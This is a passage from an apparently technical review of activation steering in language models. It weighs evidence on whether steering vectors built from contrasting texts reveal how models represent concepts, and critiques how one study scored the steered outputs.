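One objection is that gradient descent will find strange vectors if a researcher gives it a strange goal. A vector with thousands of adjustable numbers can satisfy four conditions in many ways, and the result may look nothing like a direction the model uses when it reads ordinary text. Hewitt replies that an average of activations in thousands of dimensions is also an odd object, and that vectors from gradient descent steer better while preserving the quality of the text. To argue that a difference in means is more natural, a researcher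 would need to define "natural" and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples.

There is other evidence that we can learn little from steering alone about how a model represents a concept. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, a post from a 2024 research program, describes vectors that produce very similar behavior though they are all at right angles to one another. If the model had a single direction for writing code, the typical cosine between it and 800 perpendicular vectors could be at most 1/√800, or about 0.035.

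*Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla) broke steering vectors for 950 concepts into the directions learned by a sparse autoencoder. The direction for the right concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. The autoencoder's shortcomings may partly explain this, since its features also detected concepts poorly in Wu and colleagues' benchmark.

One can answer Hewitt without defining "natural". A difference in means comes from texts alone, before anyone has seen what it does to the output, so it could fail to steer toward the concept it is named after. If it succeeds, it is better evidence about the model than a vector that produces a certain output because it was trained to, even if it is a worse tool for controlling the model. Its success doesn't show that it will keep working at untested strengths or when added to other such vectors. Hewitt accepts that models may use some directions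 linearly, and objects to relying on linearity without testing it.

### Steering with the story vectors

Scherbakov and colleagues ran the broadest such test, on 1,035 of their 1,036 concept pairs. For each pair, they had gpt-oss-120b write prompts about the pair's theme that favored neither pole, and kept 24. They steered toward each pole at three strengths (0.1, 0.25 and 0.5) and at every layer in the middle third of each model, adding the vector at every response token.

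The judge gave each response 0 to 2 points each for expressing the concept, relevance to the prompt and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero. A fully relevant and fluent response scores 2 if it clearly expresses the concept, 1.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. With the best layer and strength for each model, the average score was 1.27 for Llama 3.1 8B, 1.24 for Qwen3-8B and 1.18 for Gemma 2 9B.

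An unsteered model could average 1 on this scale, because an answer that perfectly expressed one pole would score 2 for that pole and 0 for the other. When asked whether people can change their socioeconomic circumstances, for example, Llama gave an optimistic answer without steering, and steering toward hardiness changed little. Steering toward helplessness produced the claim that people are often "stuck in their predetermined socioeconomic brackets", which is much better evidence that the vector works. The gain over unsteered answers, calculated separately for each pole, would be more informative than the average score.

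Even so, the results are hard to explain if directions built from stories have no regular relation to what a model writes. The vectors were not optimized for steering, and each average uses one layer and strength for all the concepts. Robertson and colleagues' results suggest that tuning these settings for each concept would raise the scores. Hewitt's experiments show that vectors can have erratic effects, but the results here suggest that vectors built from contrasting texts often have roughly the effects their names imply, at least when used one at a time and over a fivefold range of strengths.

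The scores are weaker evidence that each vector steers its own concept rather than a neighboring one. A judge who looks only for warmth would give full marks to a vector that mainly adds empathy. Scoring each response for several related concepts would reveal this, and steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from simply disturbing the model. Short written answers are also a limited test of behavior. Kocielnik and colleagues found that some risk vectors changed questionnaire answers but not play, even when applied at the same strength in both settings.
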